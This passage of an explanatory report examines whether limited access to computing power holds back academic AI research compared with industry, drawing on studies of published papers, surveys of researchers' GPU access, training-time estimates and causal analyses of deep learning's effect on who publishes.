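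It is less clear how much research this money buys. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but researchers had also changed which tasks they gave the agents. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Others complained about the agents' research judgment and careless output.

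Some outside evidence suggests that agents speed up the work. The Rundown AI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, but it had no comparison group without agents, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

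## Evidence from published papers

Company accounts and lists of notable models describe the most expensive AI projects. Most AI research is much smaller in scale, and published papers are the main record of it. Several teams have collected thousands of papers, mostly from conferences, which matter more than journals in AI. The teams recorded where the authors worked, what they studied and what hardware they reported.

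### Industry's growing role

Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most training compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry teams working alone built about 81%. The analysis left out models that were notable only because many people used them, so popular commercial products don't explain the academic decline. The 2025 counts of notable models suggest that this decline has continued.

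The gap was widest for models that generate language or images. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry laboratories built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest academic model of this general type, ProtT5-XXL, learned from protein sequences. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but training it took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model. Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models from outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues link this to generous state support for laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

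Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published a broader study in *Science* in 2023. According to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), their data covered 115,234 papers by 220,232 authors. They also tracked graduates' jobs, model sizes and who held the records on 20 standard AI tests.

| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
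| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The ten largest models of the year | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time holding the record on AI tests, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Industry's share of papers grew much less than its share of the largest models. Even the 38% overstates how far companies had replaced universities, because a paper counts as industry's if even one author works there. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of papers on language processing had an industry author, but only 2.68% had only industry authors. About nine in ten of the industry papers had a co-author from elsewhere. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of joint papers at leading AI conferences was flat from 2010 to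 2017 and then rose until 2020 or 2021. Part of industry's growth came from working with universities, and some academics may have gained access to company chips through this work.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell. Companies were buying far more chips as their share of papers fell, so counting papers is a poor way to judge who has the resources.

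### The movement of researchers

The share of PhD graduates going to industry rose from about a fifth to nearly 70%, one of the largest changes that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found. Companies also hired AI professors away from universities about eight times as often by the late 2010s as in 2006. In an interview for Eastwood's *Study*, an MIT article about the research, Ahmed warned that fewer academics would be left to train the next generation. He also expected researchers to follow industry's lead if companies set the tests used to judge the field's progress.

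*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to follow AI researchers who left universities for companies. Young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and their later papers tended to be less novel and less influential. Working for a company may have changed what they studied or could publish. But some decline was likely anyway, because researchers hired after unusually successful years will often have more ordinary ones next. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a related shift from open publication to patents as young researchers join large firms.

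These studies do not show how many researchers moved because of computing power. The same companies also offered higher pay and private data. Whatever their reasons, researchers who leave take skills that universities need to run large training jobs.

In medicine, universities can look for new drug targets at reasonable cost and leave the expensive clinical trials to companies. Thompson told Eastwood that AI research is harder to divide this way, because a new feature often has to build on an entire existing model. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as an advance in basic research, and companies put it into products almost immediately.

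### Effects on research topics

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for a link between the use of compute and the share of papers written only by academics. They counted terms related to large-scale computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "distributed computing", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 areas of machine learning, published between 2012 and 2021. A 10% rise in these terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of a topic's papers written only by academics. The fall was larger in language modelling, at 2.76%.

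Counting words is a crude way to measure computing, because the list includes words with other uses, such as "size", "memory" and "months". Besiroglu and colleagues report that the result held when they changed the list. The result is still a correlation, and a topic with commercial promise might attract both companies and larger experiments even if universities had plenty of chips. In an earlier study, Ahmed and Wahed tried to estimate cause and effect more directly.

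If companies draw researchers towards the same few methods, the whole field may become narrower. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos tested this idea on AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review. Software sorted the words in the abstracts into more than 500 topics. One of their three measures of diversity adds up, over all pairs of topics i and j,

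pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here p is a topic's share of the research and d is the distance between two topics, which is greater if they rarely appear in the same paper. If two unrelated topics (d = 1) each have half of the research, the result is 0.25. If one has 90% and the other has 10%, the result falls to 0.09.

On this measure, diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Results were broadly similar with other ways of choosing papers and topics. Klinger and colleagues then drew random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, and the company papers were less diverse on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommender systems, advertising and the hardware for neural networks. Academics did relatively more work on health, law and ethics.

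The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how many papers each had published. On the two measures that take account of topic shares, companies' research was narrower in all 12 versions of the analysis, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain in only three. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced their research, but their researchers may instead have chosen the same methods because they were promising.

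A narrower field isn't necessarily worse off, because researchers may have dropped methods that did not work. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some academics may stick to older methods because they lack the equipment for newer ones, in which case a shortage of chips would make research look more diverse. The data end in August 2020, before ChatGPT drew many more researchers to language models.

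### Outside scrutiny

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute divide could leave influential models with too little outside scrutiny. They accept that companies have reasons to look for faults and can study a product in large-scale use in ways that academics seldom can. But they doubt that companies' incentives are strong enough. Customers and regulators often don't understand the risks well enough to demand safer products. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society rather than on the company. A company that spends longer on testing may also lose customers to a faster competitor.

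Academics, especially those with tenure, can criticise a company's model at less risk to their careers. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a well-known critique of large language models by Bender and colleagues, over which one of the Google co-authors reportedly lost her job. Besiroglu and colleagues also expect academics to publish more about the weaknesses of their own models, since companies have trade secrets and reputations to protect. If companies build most large models and share less about them, outsiders will find fewer of the faults.

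To test whether companies share less, the team took a random sample of 565 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Of these, 94 presented a new model. All-academic teams released the code for 81% of their new models. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, the estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 32 percentage points lower, at 49%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 94 models. Given its standard error, the industry rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 80%.

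Later evidence from published papers suggests the opposite. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* compared how well academic and industry papers documented seven things that help others repeat an experiment. Academic papers did better earlier in the decade, but industry papers had overtaken them by its end. This may be because companies now publish fewer papers, and those they still publish are mostly academic in style. Better documentation of those papers is weak evidence about the commercial models that Besiroglu and colleagues had in mind.

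Outsiders can examine a model without training one if its developer gives them access. Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Some questions need more computing power. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to check a company's model for fairness is to build a different model for comparison, which takes resources. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend public computing for research on safety and on how models work, controlled access to company models, and independent audits. Access is probably more important than computing power for testing how a finished model behaves.

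### The hardware that authors report

Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with industry authors at NeurIPS 2021 reported hardware with an average peak speed five times that of other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams. The sample size is unclear, because a chart caption gives it as 2,333 papers, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519 and compute estimates for only 109.

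*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, by Hao, Huang and colleagues, found a much weaker difference in later papers. From the 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, the team selected 5,889 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. Among papers that reported the number of GPUs used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large clusters.

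Academic and industry papers used similar numbers of GPUs but differed more in total peak speed, where industry dominated the top of the range. The comparison may understate industry's role, because it assigns each paper to the senior author's first-listed institution. If a professor's student ran the experiments on a company's cluster during an internship, the paper still counts as academic.

The kind of research also helps to explain the small numbers of GPUs. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt mainly with pre-training, and these used significantly more GPUs than the others. Nearly half studied how finished models run or behave, and 36.1% dealt with fine-tuning and other work after pre-training. Conference rules may also help smaller groups. The Conference on Language Modeling, for instance, asks reviewers to remember that most researchers have no access to large-scale computing.

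In August 2026, Chen, Bao and colleagues, in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, reported on a larger set of 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured the GPU capability of each paper's largest reported set-up:

capability = number of GPUs × peak speed of each GPU

Eight A100s, for example, have a capability of 8 × 312 = 2,496 trillion FLOP per second. The median paper's capability rose from 91 trillion in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s. Over the whole period, 95% of the papers with usable figures had a capability of at most 6,048 trillion, or about six H100s.

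Papers with industry authors reported 84.8% more capability than others from the same year, conference and topic. This is far below the fivefold difference at NeurIPS 2021, partly because the two studies calculated it differently. Besiroglu and colleagues compared averages, which a few enormous clusters can pull upwards, while Chen and colleagues compared logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme values and better reflect the typical difference.

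### Missing hardware reports

Most papers do not give enough information to compare the computing power they used. Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only 16.5% of the papers they studied. Chen and colleagues found both the number and the GPU model in 38.5% of theirs, and this share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

Part of the gap in the first study comes from its method. The team used a language model to extract the figures, then had two researchers check 312 papers by hand. The researchers found GPU numbers in 172 of the papers, but the model found them in only 116, so it missed about a third of the reported numbers. Chen and colleagues tested their extraction software on 400 hand-checked papers and found it considerably more accurate.

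Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about the same 312 papers. For 140 of these papers, the team could compare the author's answer with the published number.

| Author's answer compared with the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs than the paper reported | 65 | 46.4% |
| The same number | 54 | 38.6% |
| Fewer GPUs | 21 | 15.0% |

Some authors said they had left experiments out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one that ran most of the experiments. Published numbers therefore tend to understate what a project used, much as the cost of a final training run understates the cost of developing a model. The survey cannot show whether companies understate more than universities, because few of the authors who answered worked in industry.

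Missing reports would bias the comparison between the two groups if companies were more likely to leave out their hardware. After allowing for year, conference and topic, Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry authors were only one percentage point more likely to give full details, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points less likely to 4.5 points more likely. This check cannot rule out that the companies with the largest clusters are the ones that leave out their hardware.

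Even a complete list of a project's hardware gives little indication of how much computing the project used, because eight A100s are listed the same way whether they ran for an afternoon or a year. Chen and colleagues read 240 papers that reported GPUs and found that only 38.3% gave any information about running time, number of runs or similar quantities. Researchers who use a commercial model through an API may report no hardware at all, even though their experiments run on the developer's chips.

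### GPUs and citations

Chen and colleagues found that computing power was much more concentrated than citations or awards. Among papers from 2020 to 2023, the 20% with the most GPU capability had 84–90% of the total capability each year, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Of these high-capability papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited 10% for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

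A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding capability to the statistical model increased the share of variation in citation rank that the model accounted for (R²) by only 0.42 percentage points. With a different citation ranking, the rise was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

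The link looks stronger in raw citation counts, where a tenfold increase in capability was associated with 61% more expected citations. Raw counts give more weight to a few extremely successful papers. In a ranking, if the same number of papers lie between 50 and 60 citations as between 500 and 5,000, the two steps are treated much the same. Comparing papers within a topic may also hide part of the advantage. If more GPUs let a group enter a popular field such as AI agents, the estimate leaves out the extra citations that come with the field.

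Hao and colleagues also found that citations were modestly linked to the number of GPUs and more strongly linked to total peak speed. *Chasing Compute* (Hao, Huang and colleagues), on the project's website, instead highlights a link between computing power and acceptance by conferences. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the eight conferences publishes its rejected papers, and its accepted and rejected papers used very similar amounts of computing.

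A paper's citation count may depend more on who wrote it than on the hardware used. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for other papers, and a clear gap remained after they adjusted for topic and year. Well-known companies attract attention whatever equipment they use, and they can release software that its users cite.

### Why papers and inventories differ

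A median of four GPUs per paper is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's researchers alone had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s in 2025, because the median counts every paper equally, no matter how many chips it used. If 999 papers each used four A100s and one used 63,000 H100s, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, the median would still be four GPUs, but the one large project would have 98% of the total computing power.

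That one paper would probably be missing, because developers no longer disclose the hardware behind many leading models, and Chen and colleagues did not include company technical reports, where such details would be most likely to appear. Klinger and colleagues likewise note that their data leave out unpublished company research. The studies therefore compare universities only with the research that companies choose to publish, which may well use much less computing than the research they keep private.

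University groups also choose questions that suit their equipment. A group with four GPUs is more likely to test an existing model than to plan a large pre-training run, so its paper does not show what it would have done with 4,000. The similar GPU counts in academic and industry papers therefore do not rule out a large difference in what the two groups could attempt.

Citations reflect how useful a paper's method, dataset or analysis is to other researchers, not how capable a model is. A good test for language models can be widely cited even if its authors trained no models. The millions of people who use a commercial model do not cite it. The weak link between GPUs and citations is therefore good evidence that small groups can do influential research, but very weak evidence about whether they could build a leading model.

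## Evidence from surveys of researchers

Surveys can cover abandoned projects that do not appear in published papers. The results of the two best-known ones seem to conflict on how much a shortage of chips matters. AI researchers in one survey worried more about people and data than about computing power, while most academics in the other could not run all the experiments they wanted.

### Talent, data and compute

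In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues analysed 410 complete and 123 partial responses in *Resource Democratization* (2024). Of those who finished the questionnaire, 67% worked at universities and 29% in industry.

The researchers rated how important different factors were to their most significant project of the previous five years. Among them, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. For two-thirds of respondents, this project was also their most compute-intensive, so the lower rating for compute does not simply reflect small projects.

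Gelles and colleagues also asked what respondents would pay for first if their project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Around a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often because of missing data or too few researchers than because of insufficient compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute. On a separate question, 43% said they had never rejected a project for that reason. Lack of compute thus seems to have changed many projects without stopping them.

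In CSET's survey, 59% of researchers strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, but only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share was 31% for the past decade and 53% for the next. CSET warned that researchers may favour algorithms because they find them more interesting than buying chips, according to a summary of its first report on the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Since 2022, developers have not acted as if compute were becoming less important.

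Compute was also a secondary reason for leaving academia. According to Gilbert + Tobin, 35% of academics named better computing resources as a significant factor in a possible move to industry, and 70% named pay. The 12 researchers Work interviewed in 2016 mostly talked about freedom. Some preferred companies because they no longer had to raise money. One had returned to a university after a company laid off the whole research group, and now had far fewer resources but could decide how to use them. Half mentioned that there were too few faculty jobs. Most expected companies to lose interest in machine learning eventually and many researchers to return to universities, which has not happened.

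### Who answered the Georgetown survey

CSET collected the addresses of 27,172 people with US affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. It added 3,894 industry researchers, whom it found through LinkedIn. If CSET wrote to everyone on both lists, the response rate was

(410 + 123) / (27,172 + 3,894) ≈ 1.7%

Some addresses were out of date, so the response rate among people who received the invitation was probably somewhat higher. With so few responses, the results could be far off if people with a particular view of compute were more likely to reply. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public archive, reports that adding another 47 responses gathered through professional networks did not change the core results. This is only a partial check, because those 47 people were also volunteers.

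Most of the researchers surveyed had already published at a leading venue, so the sample would not include a doctoral student who never finished a paper because the department had no GPUs.

The date of the main survey is a bigger problem. CSET sent it out in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many more researchers have since turned to large language models. In the papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the median GPU capability at language-processing conferences rose nearly fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. A survey today might well find more concern about compute, but it might also find more people who work on finished models through an API and need hardly any chips.

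### How many GPUs researchers can use

Georgetown respondents at universities had spent less on compute than those in industry, but Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference in the GPU-hours the two groups used for their most compute-intensive project. Spending is a poor measure of compute use because researchers may pay nothing to use their university's own cluster. But GPU-hours don't account for the type of GPU. An hour on an A100 provides about four and a half times as much peak computing as an hour on an RTX 3090, the desktop card that many academics use.

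The survey also recorded GPU-hours in broad brackets, the highest of which was "more than 500,000". The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training run, about 184 million GPU-hours, would fall in the same bracket as a project 300 times smaller. The brackets describe typical researchers' use reasonably well, but they cannot show how much more compute the largest projects use.

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey, from July 2021, in which a few respondents had access to most of the GPUs. Of the 312 members of the language-processing community questioned, 229 estimated how many GPUs they could use, and 62% of those reported fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, and together they had 86% of all the GPUs reported. One of them had 3,000, more than a quarter of the total.

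People at large companies generally had more GPUs than the others, but Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the five job groups they compared. They concluded that a few extreme cases, rather than industry as a whole, had far more computing power. That may be right, but with 229 people in five groups and a few enormous values, the test could have missed even a large difference between typical members of the groups.

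Khandelwal and colleagues asked more detailed questions in April 2024, including what kinds of GPU academics could use and for how long. They recruited 50 respondents at 35 institutions by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. About 60% were doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, while better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest type in the survey.

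Of respondents, 66% rated their access to GPUs at three out of five or lower, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Some complained about queues. One sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines.

The sample of 50 is small, and people unhappy with their equipment had more reason to answer. Even a random sample of that size would give the 66% figure a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. But other evidence also suggests that academics typically have a handful of GPUs. Lee and colleagues found much the same three years earlier, and the GPU counts in published papers are similar.

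### Experiments that researchers could not run

In the 2021 survey, 57% of the language researchers had been unable at some point in the previous year to run an experiment important to one of their projects. About a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce earlier results. Students had this problem significantly more often than researchers at large companies, the clearest difference between job groups.

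Peer review can make a shortage of chips worse. In the same survey, 30% said reviewers had asked them for experiments they could not afford, and most thought the requests unjustified. In 2016, an academic told Work that reviewers had begun to expect experiments on Atari games, often unnecessarily, because Google DeepMind had made them popular. A company can therefore make publishing more expensive for everyone, even if none of its employees review the papers.

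Three-quarters of the language researchers said they would benefit if developers released small versions of their models alongside large ones. In 2022, a major language-processing conference responded to the survey by adding a track for research on efficient methods.

### Planning within one's means

University groups tend to choose questions that suit their equipment, so when a survey asks whether a lack of compute has stopped any of their projects, they can truthfully say no. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita suggested that this applied to their own results, because academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that did not need much.

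One Georgetown respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and said there were several lifetimes' worth of such work. In the 2021 survey, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but had the least trouble running their experiments, probably because they had chosen work that suited their equipment.

The same habit may explain why, in the Georgetown survey, concern about future access to compute rose with the number of GPU-hours respondents had used. Academics near the top of that range were the most concerned. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed a project for lack of compute. Even people at Nvidia, which designs the chips, want more of them. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was that it wanted higher limits on its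 use of AI.

Low concern among light users of compute is poor evidence that they would gain nothing from more chips. Some chose questions that need little computing because they find them interesting, while others had no alternative. The Georgetown questionnaire could not separate the two groups. It would be better to ask researchers what project they would start with a hundred times as much compute.

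Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users would be quickest to take up any new public resource, which could widen the gap between them and light users. When they asked which government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Grants can pay for chips as well as people, so this preference does not mean researchers consider compute unimportant. Musser, who led CSET's first report on the survey, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field, not just a few "important but anomalous language models". Those models have since become much more central to AI research.

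### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what academics could do with the equipment they reported having. They took nine well-known language and vision models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and estimated how long it would take to retrain each from scratch on one to eight GPUs of four types. They kept the models and training recipes unchanged, so any gain came from newer hardware and better use of it.

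For each combination, the team found the largest batch of examples that would fit in memory. It then timed three rounds of processing and three updates to the model's parameters, and multiplied those times to estimate how long all the training steps would take. The study took about 2,000 GPU-hours, far less than training all the models would have taken.

The table gives the results for four models from the Pythia family, which a non-profit group released for research in 2023.

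| Model size (parameters) | Four A100s, default settings | Four A100s, best settings | Eight H100s, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 1 billion | 41 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | could not run | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | could not run | 170 days | 32 days |

The original developers trained the 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia-1B, on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Training it on four A100s takes 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. A well-equipped academic could reserve four GPUs for that long, but few could keep them for the 170 days that the largest model needs.

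Three of the methods behind the gain speed up training at almost no cost to the user:

- A compiler translates the researcher's general-purpose code into instructions that suit the GPU.
- Hand-written routines replace the standard code for some of the most demanding steps. One of them, FlashAttention, handles the step in which a language model relates each token to the others.
- On some calculations, the GPU ignores the last 13 binary digits of each 32-bit number before multiplying. This makes the multiplication much faster and has no effect on how well the model learns.

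Three more methods save memory but require extra work. Checkpointing keeps only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the rest when needed. Sharding divides the model's parameters and the numbers used to adjust them among the GPUs, so no GPU has to store a full copy. Offloading moves some of this data to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower to reach.

Saving memory can also shorten training, because the GPU can process larger batches. The best combination cut training time by up to 71% compared with the first three methods alone. But a typical combination of memory-saving methods made training 1.7 times slower than using none of them. The team therefore tried up to 22 combinations for each model and machine, which usually took a few hours, and released the software so that others could do the same.

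The 18-day figure is probably too optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues put Pythia-1B's training compute at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Running constantly at peak speed, four A100s would need

1.9 × 10^21 / (4 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 million seconds

or 17.6 days. The estimate thus implies that the chips would reach almost 100% of their peak speed, although 30–50% is typical in large runs. A single machine wastes less time on communication than a large cluster does, but hardly that much less. At 50% utilisation the run would take five weeks. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that real training runs may have overheads that their short measurements missed.

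Pythia-1B is also a modest target by current standards. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's annex is smaller, but training it took nearly 70 times as much compute because it used far more text. Even at the optimistic speed, four A100s would need more than three years to train that model.

Small training runs are still valuable for research. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its success largely to its training objective, the measure of error that training reduces. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that they had overestimated the objective's role. Academic groups could run more of these experiments if they knew what their machines could handle, although each comparison takes at least two training runs.

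Researchers can train a model faster if they spend more on equipment. At September 2024 prices, a computer with two RTX 3090s cost about $4,000 and would train Pythia-1B in 108 days, while a machine with four H100s cost $130,000 and would take eight days.

### Students, teaching colleges and other countries

Most surveys reach researchers who already have some equipment. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports what teaching staff and other experts said at a series of roundtables in the United States. They described students who wanted to try ambitious projects but could not get GPUs. Even where a university had a computing centre, researchers were its main users and classes had to compete for time. Many teachers relied on Google's Colab service, which the experts considered inadequate for advanced projects.

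*Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) describes similar shortages around Memphis, Tennessee, where many regional universities, undergraduate institutions and community colleges have limited access to GPUs. Students there also have less experience with computing clusters than students at leading research universities, so new chips alone would not be enough. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls public cloud services good enough for leading research but usually too expensive. This fits the finding by Khandelwal and colleagues that 85% of academics had no budget for cloud services.

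These accounts describe the problem but don't measure how common it is. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* reports a more recent survey than the Georgetown one, but its sample of 229 authors includes only people who had published on large models. In November 2026 Allen and Taufer were still citing the 2024 figures on academics' GPUs, and they called for new surveys and interviews at a wider range of institutions. They also want to know how much time researchers spend applying for and managing grants, which is a heavier burden at colleges with large teaching loads and few administrators.

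Evidence from outside North America and Europe is especially scarce. Lee and colleagues received no responses from Africa and only 14% of their responses from Asia and Australia. A respondent in Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while one in Switzerland was looking forward to a national system with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities.

### Why the main surveys can both be right

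The findings of the two main surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. Most researchers put talent first when they had to compare compute with other needs, but most reported a shortage of compute when they were asked about it on its own.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported shortage of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, July 2021 | 312 language researchers | 57% could not run an important experiment in the past year |
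| Gelles and colleagues, mid-2022 | 533 US researchers in universities, industry and government | 76% at least sometimes revised projects over two years |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, April 2024 | 50 academics | 66% rated their access to GPUs at three out of five or lower |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but all three support the same conclusion. A professor with only four GPUs may want more and still believe that another good researcher would help the project most.

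The budget question also concerns a fairly small change. Suppose a group spends $200,000 a year and its budget doubles. The extra money would buy a machine with eight A100s or pay four postdoctoral researchers for a year. The machine would let the group run more of its usual experiments, but would still need about 2.7 years to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Hiring people may well be the better choice, even for a group that would train large models if it could. The Georgetown answers are therefore good evidence of how researchers would spend a somewhat larger grant, but they give little indication of what they would do with a thousand times as much compute.

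## Studies of cause and effect

Many researchers want more computing power, and papers that use more of it get somewhat more citations, but neither fact shows what would happen if a group that lacks chips received them. Strong groups win larger grants, attract better students and buy better equipment, so they would probably publish more than others even on identical hardware. Suppose laboratories with a cluster publish 20 papers a year each and laboratories without one publish 10. If those with a cluster would have published 17 without it, the cluster accounts for only 3 of the 10 extra papers.

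Selection of this kind can be large. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) studied the first digital computers at American universities. Researchers who took up computers published more papers and received 4.3 times as many citations as those who did not. Among papers by the same author, adjusting for subject and year, those that involved computers received only about 20% more citations.

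### Deep learning and who publishes

Ahmed and Wahed used the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest as an event that suddenly changed what AI researchers needed. Few people expected a neural network trained on GPUs to win it, so organisations could not have prepared for the change. The data cover 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten are AI conferences, and the other 47 cover subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing, which deep learning affected much less.

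A simple design, called difference-in-differences, would compare the change at AI conferences after 2012 with the change at the others. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They used the generalised synthetic control method instead, which predicts each AI conference separately. For a given conference, year and type of organisation, the prediction is

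papers = a + b + β × S + λ × f

Here a is the conference's usual level, b is a change common to all conferences that year, and S is the total number of papers at the conference. The hidden trend f rises and falls over the years, and λ measures how strongly a particular conference follows it. There can be several such trends. The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the papers at each conference each year with at least one author from, say, a large technology firm.
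2. Use the 47 comparison conferences to estimate the yearly changes, the hidden trends and the effect of a conference's size.
3. Use the years before 2012 to find the values of a and λ that best fit each AI conference.
4. Predict each AI conference's count from 2012 onwards, subtract the prediction from the actual count, and average the differences.

The table gives the average difference in papers per conference per year. The first column counts a paper in full for every group with an author on it. The second divides each paper among its authors and their affiliations.

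| Group | Full count | Divided count |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (may be chance) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (may be chance) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The firms' gain was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Much of it came from working with leading universities. Firms added about 41 papers per conference with universities, but only eight on their own. They added 26 with universities in the top 50 and four with those ranked 301–500. Both leading groups gain much less when authors share the credit because many of the added papers are joint work that otherwise counts in full for each group.

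The hundred universities ranked 201–300 published 14.3 fewer papers per conference than predicted, or roughly 1.4 fewer papers a year for each university across all ten conferences. They may still have published more than before 2012. Historically Black colleges and universities showed no measurable effect, probably because they had few papers to lose. Together they had 260 papers at the AI conferences in 20 years, and 157 of those came from one university.

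Two checks support the estimates for large firms. Ahmed and Wahed found no jump when they pretended the event had happened in 2009, or when they treated two software engineering conferences as AI conferences. The result for leading universities is less stable. Using the US News ranking instead of the QS ranking cuts the top 50's gain from 40 papers to 19, but barely changes the loss for universities ranked 201–300.

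The comparison conferences are also an imperfect guide. Firms that moved their researchers into AI may have published less elsewhere, which would lower the prediction and exaggerate their gain. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this problem. AI conferences also grew much larger than most others after 2012, and the method assumes that each group's papers increase with a conference's size as they do in other subjects. If they do not, the error will look like an effect of deep learning.

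### Whether compute was the reason

Deep learning needed GPUs, large datasets and people who knew how to train neural networks, and it also promised profits. Any of these could have given large firms an advantage. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute in two ways, but neither measured the hardware that any organisation had.

They first used OpenAI's estimates of the compute behind each year's best-known AI models. At AI conferences, an increase of one standard deviation in this series was associated with 29 more papers from firms, four more from top-50 universities, and fewer from universities ranked below 100. But the series has only one value a year, the same for Google as for a small college. Researchers' pay and companies' interest in AI were rising at the same time and could have produced the same pattern. The 2019 value also makes up about 85% of the total for all 20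 years, so the estimate mostly compares 2019 with earlier years.

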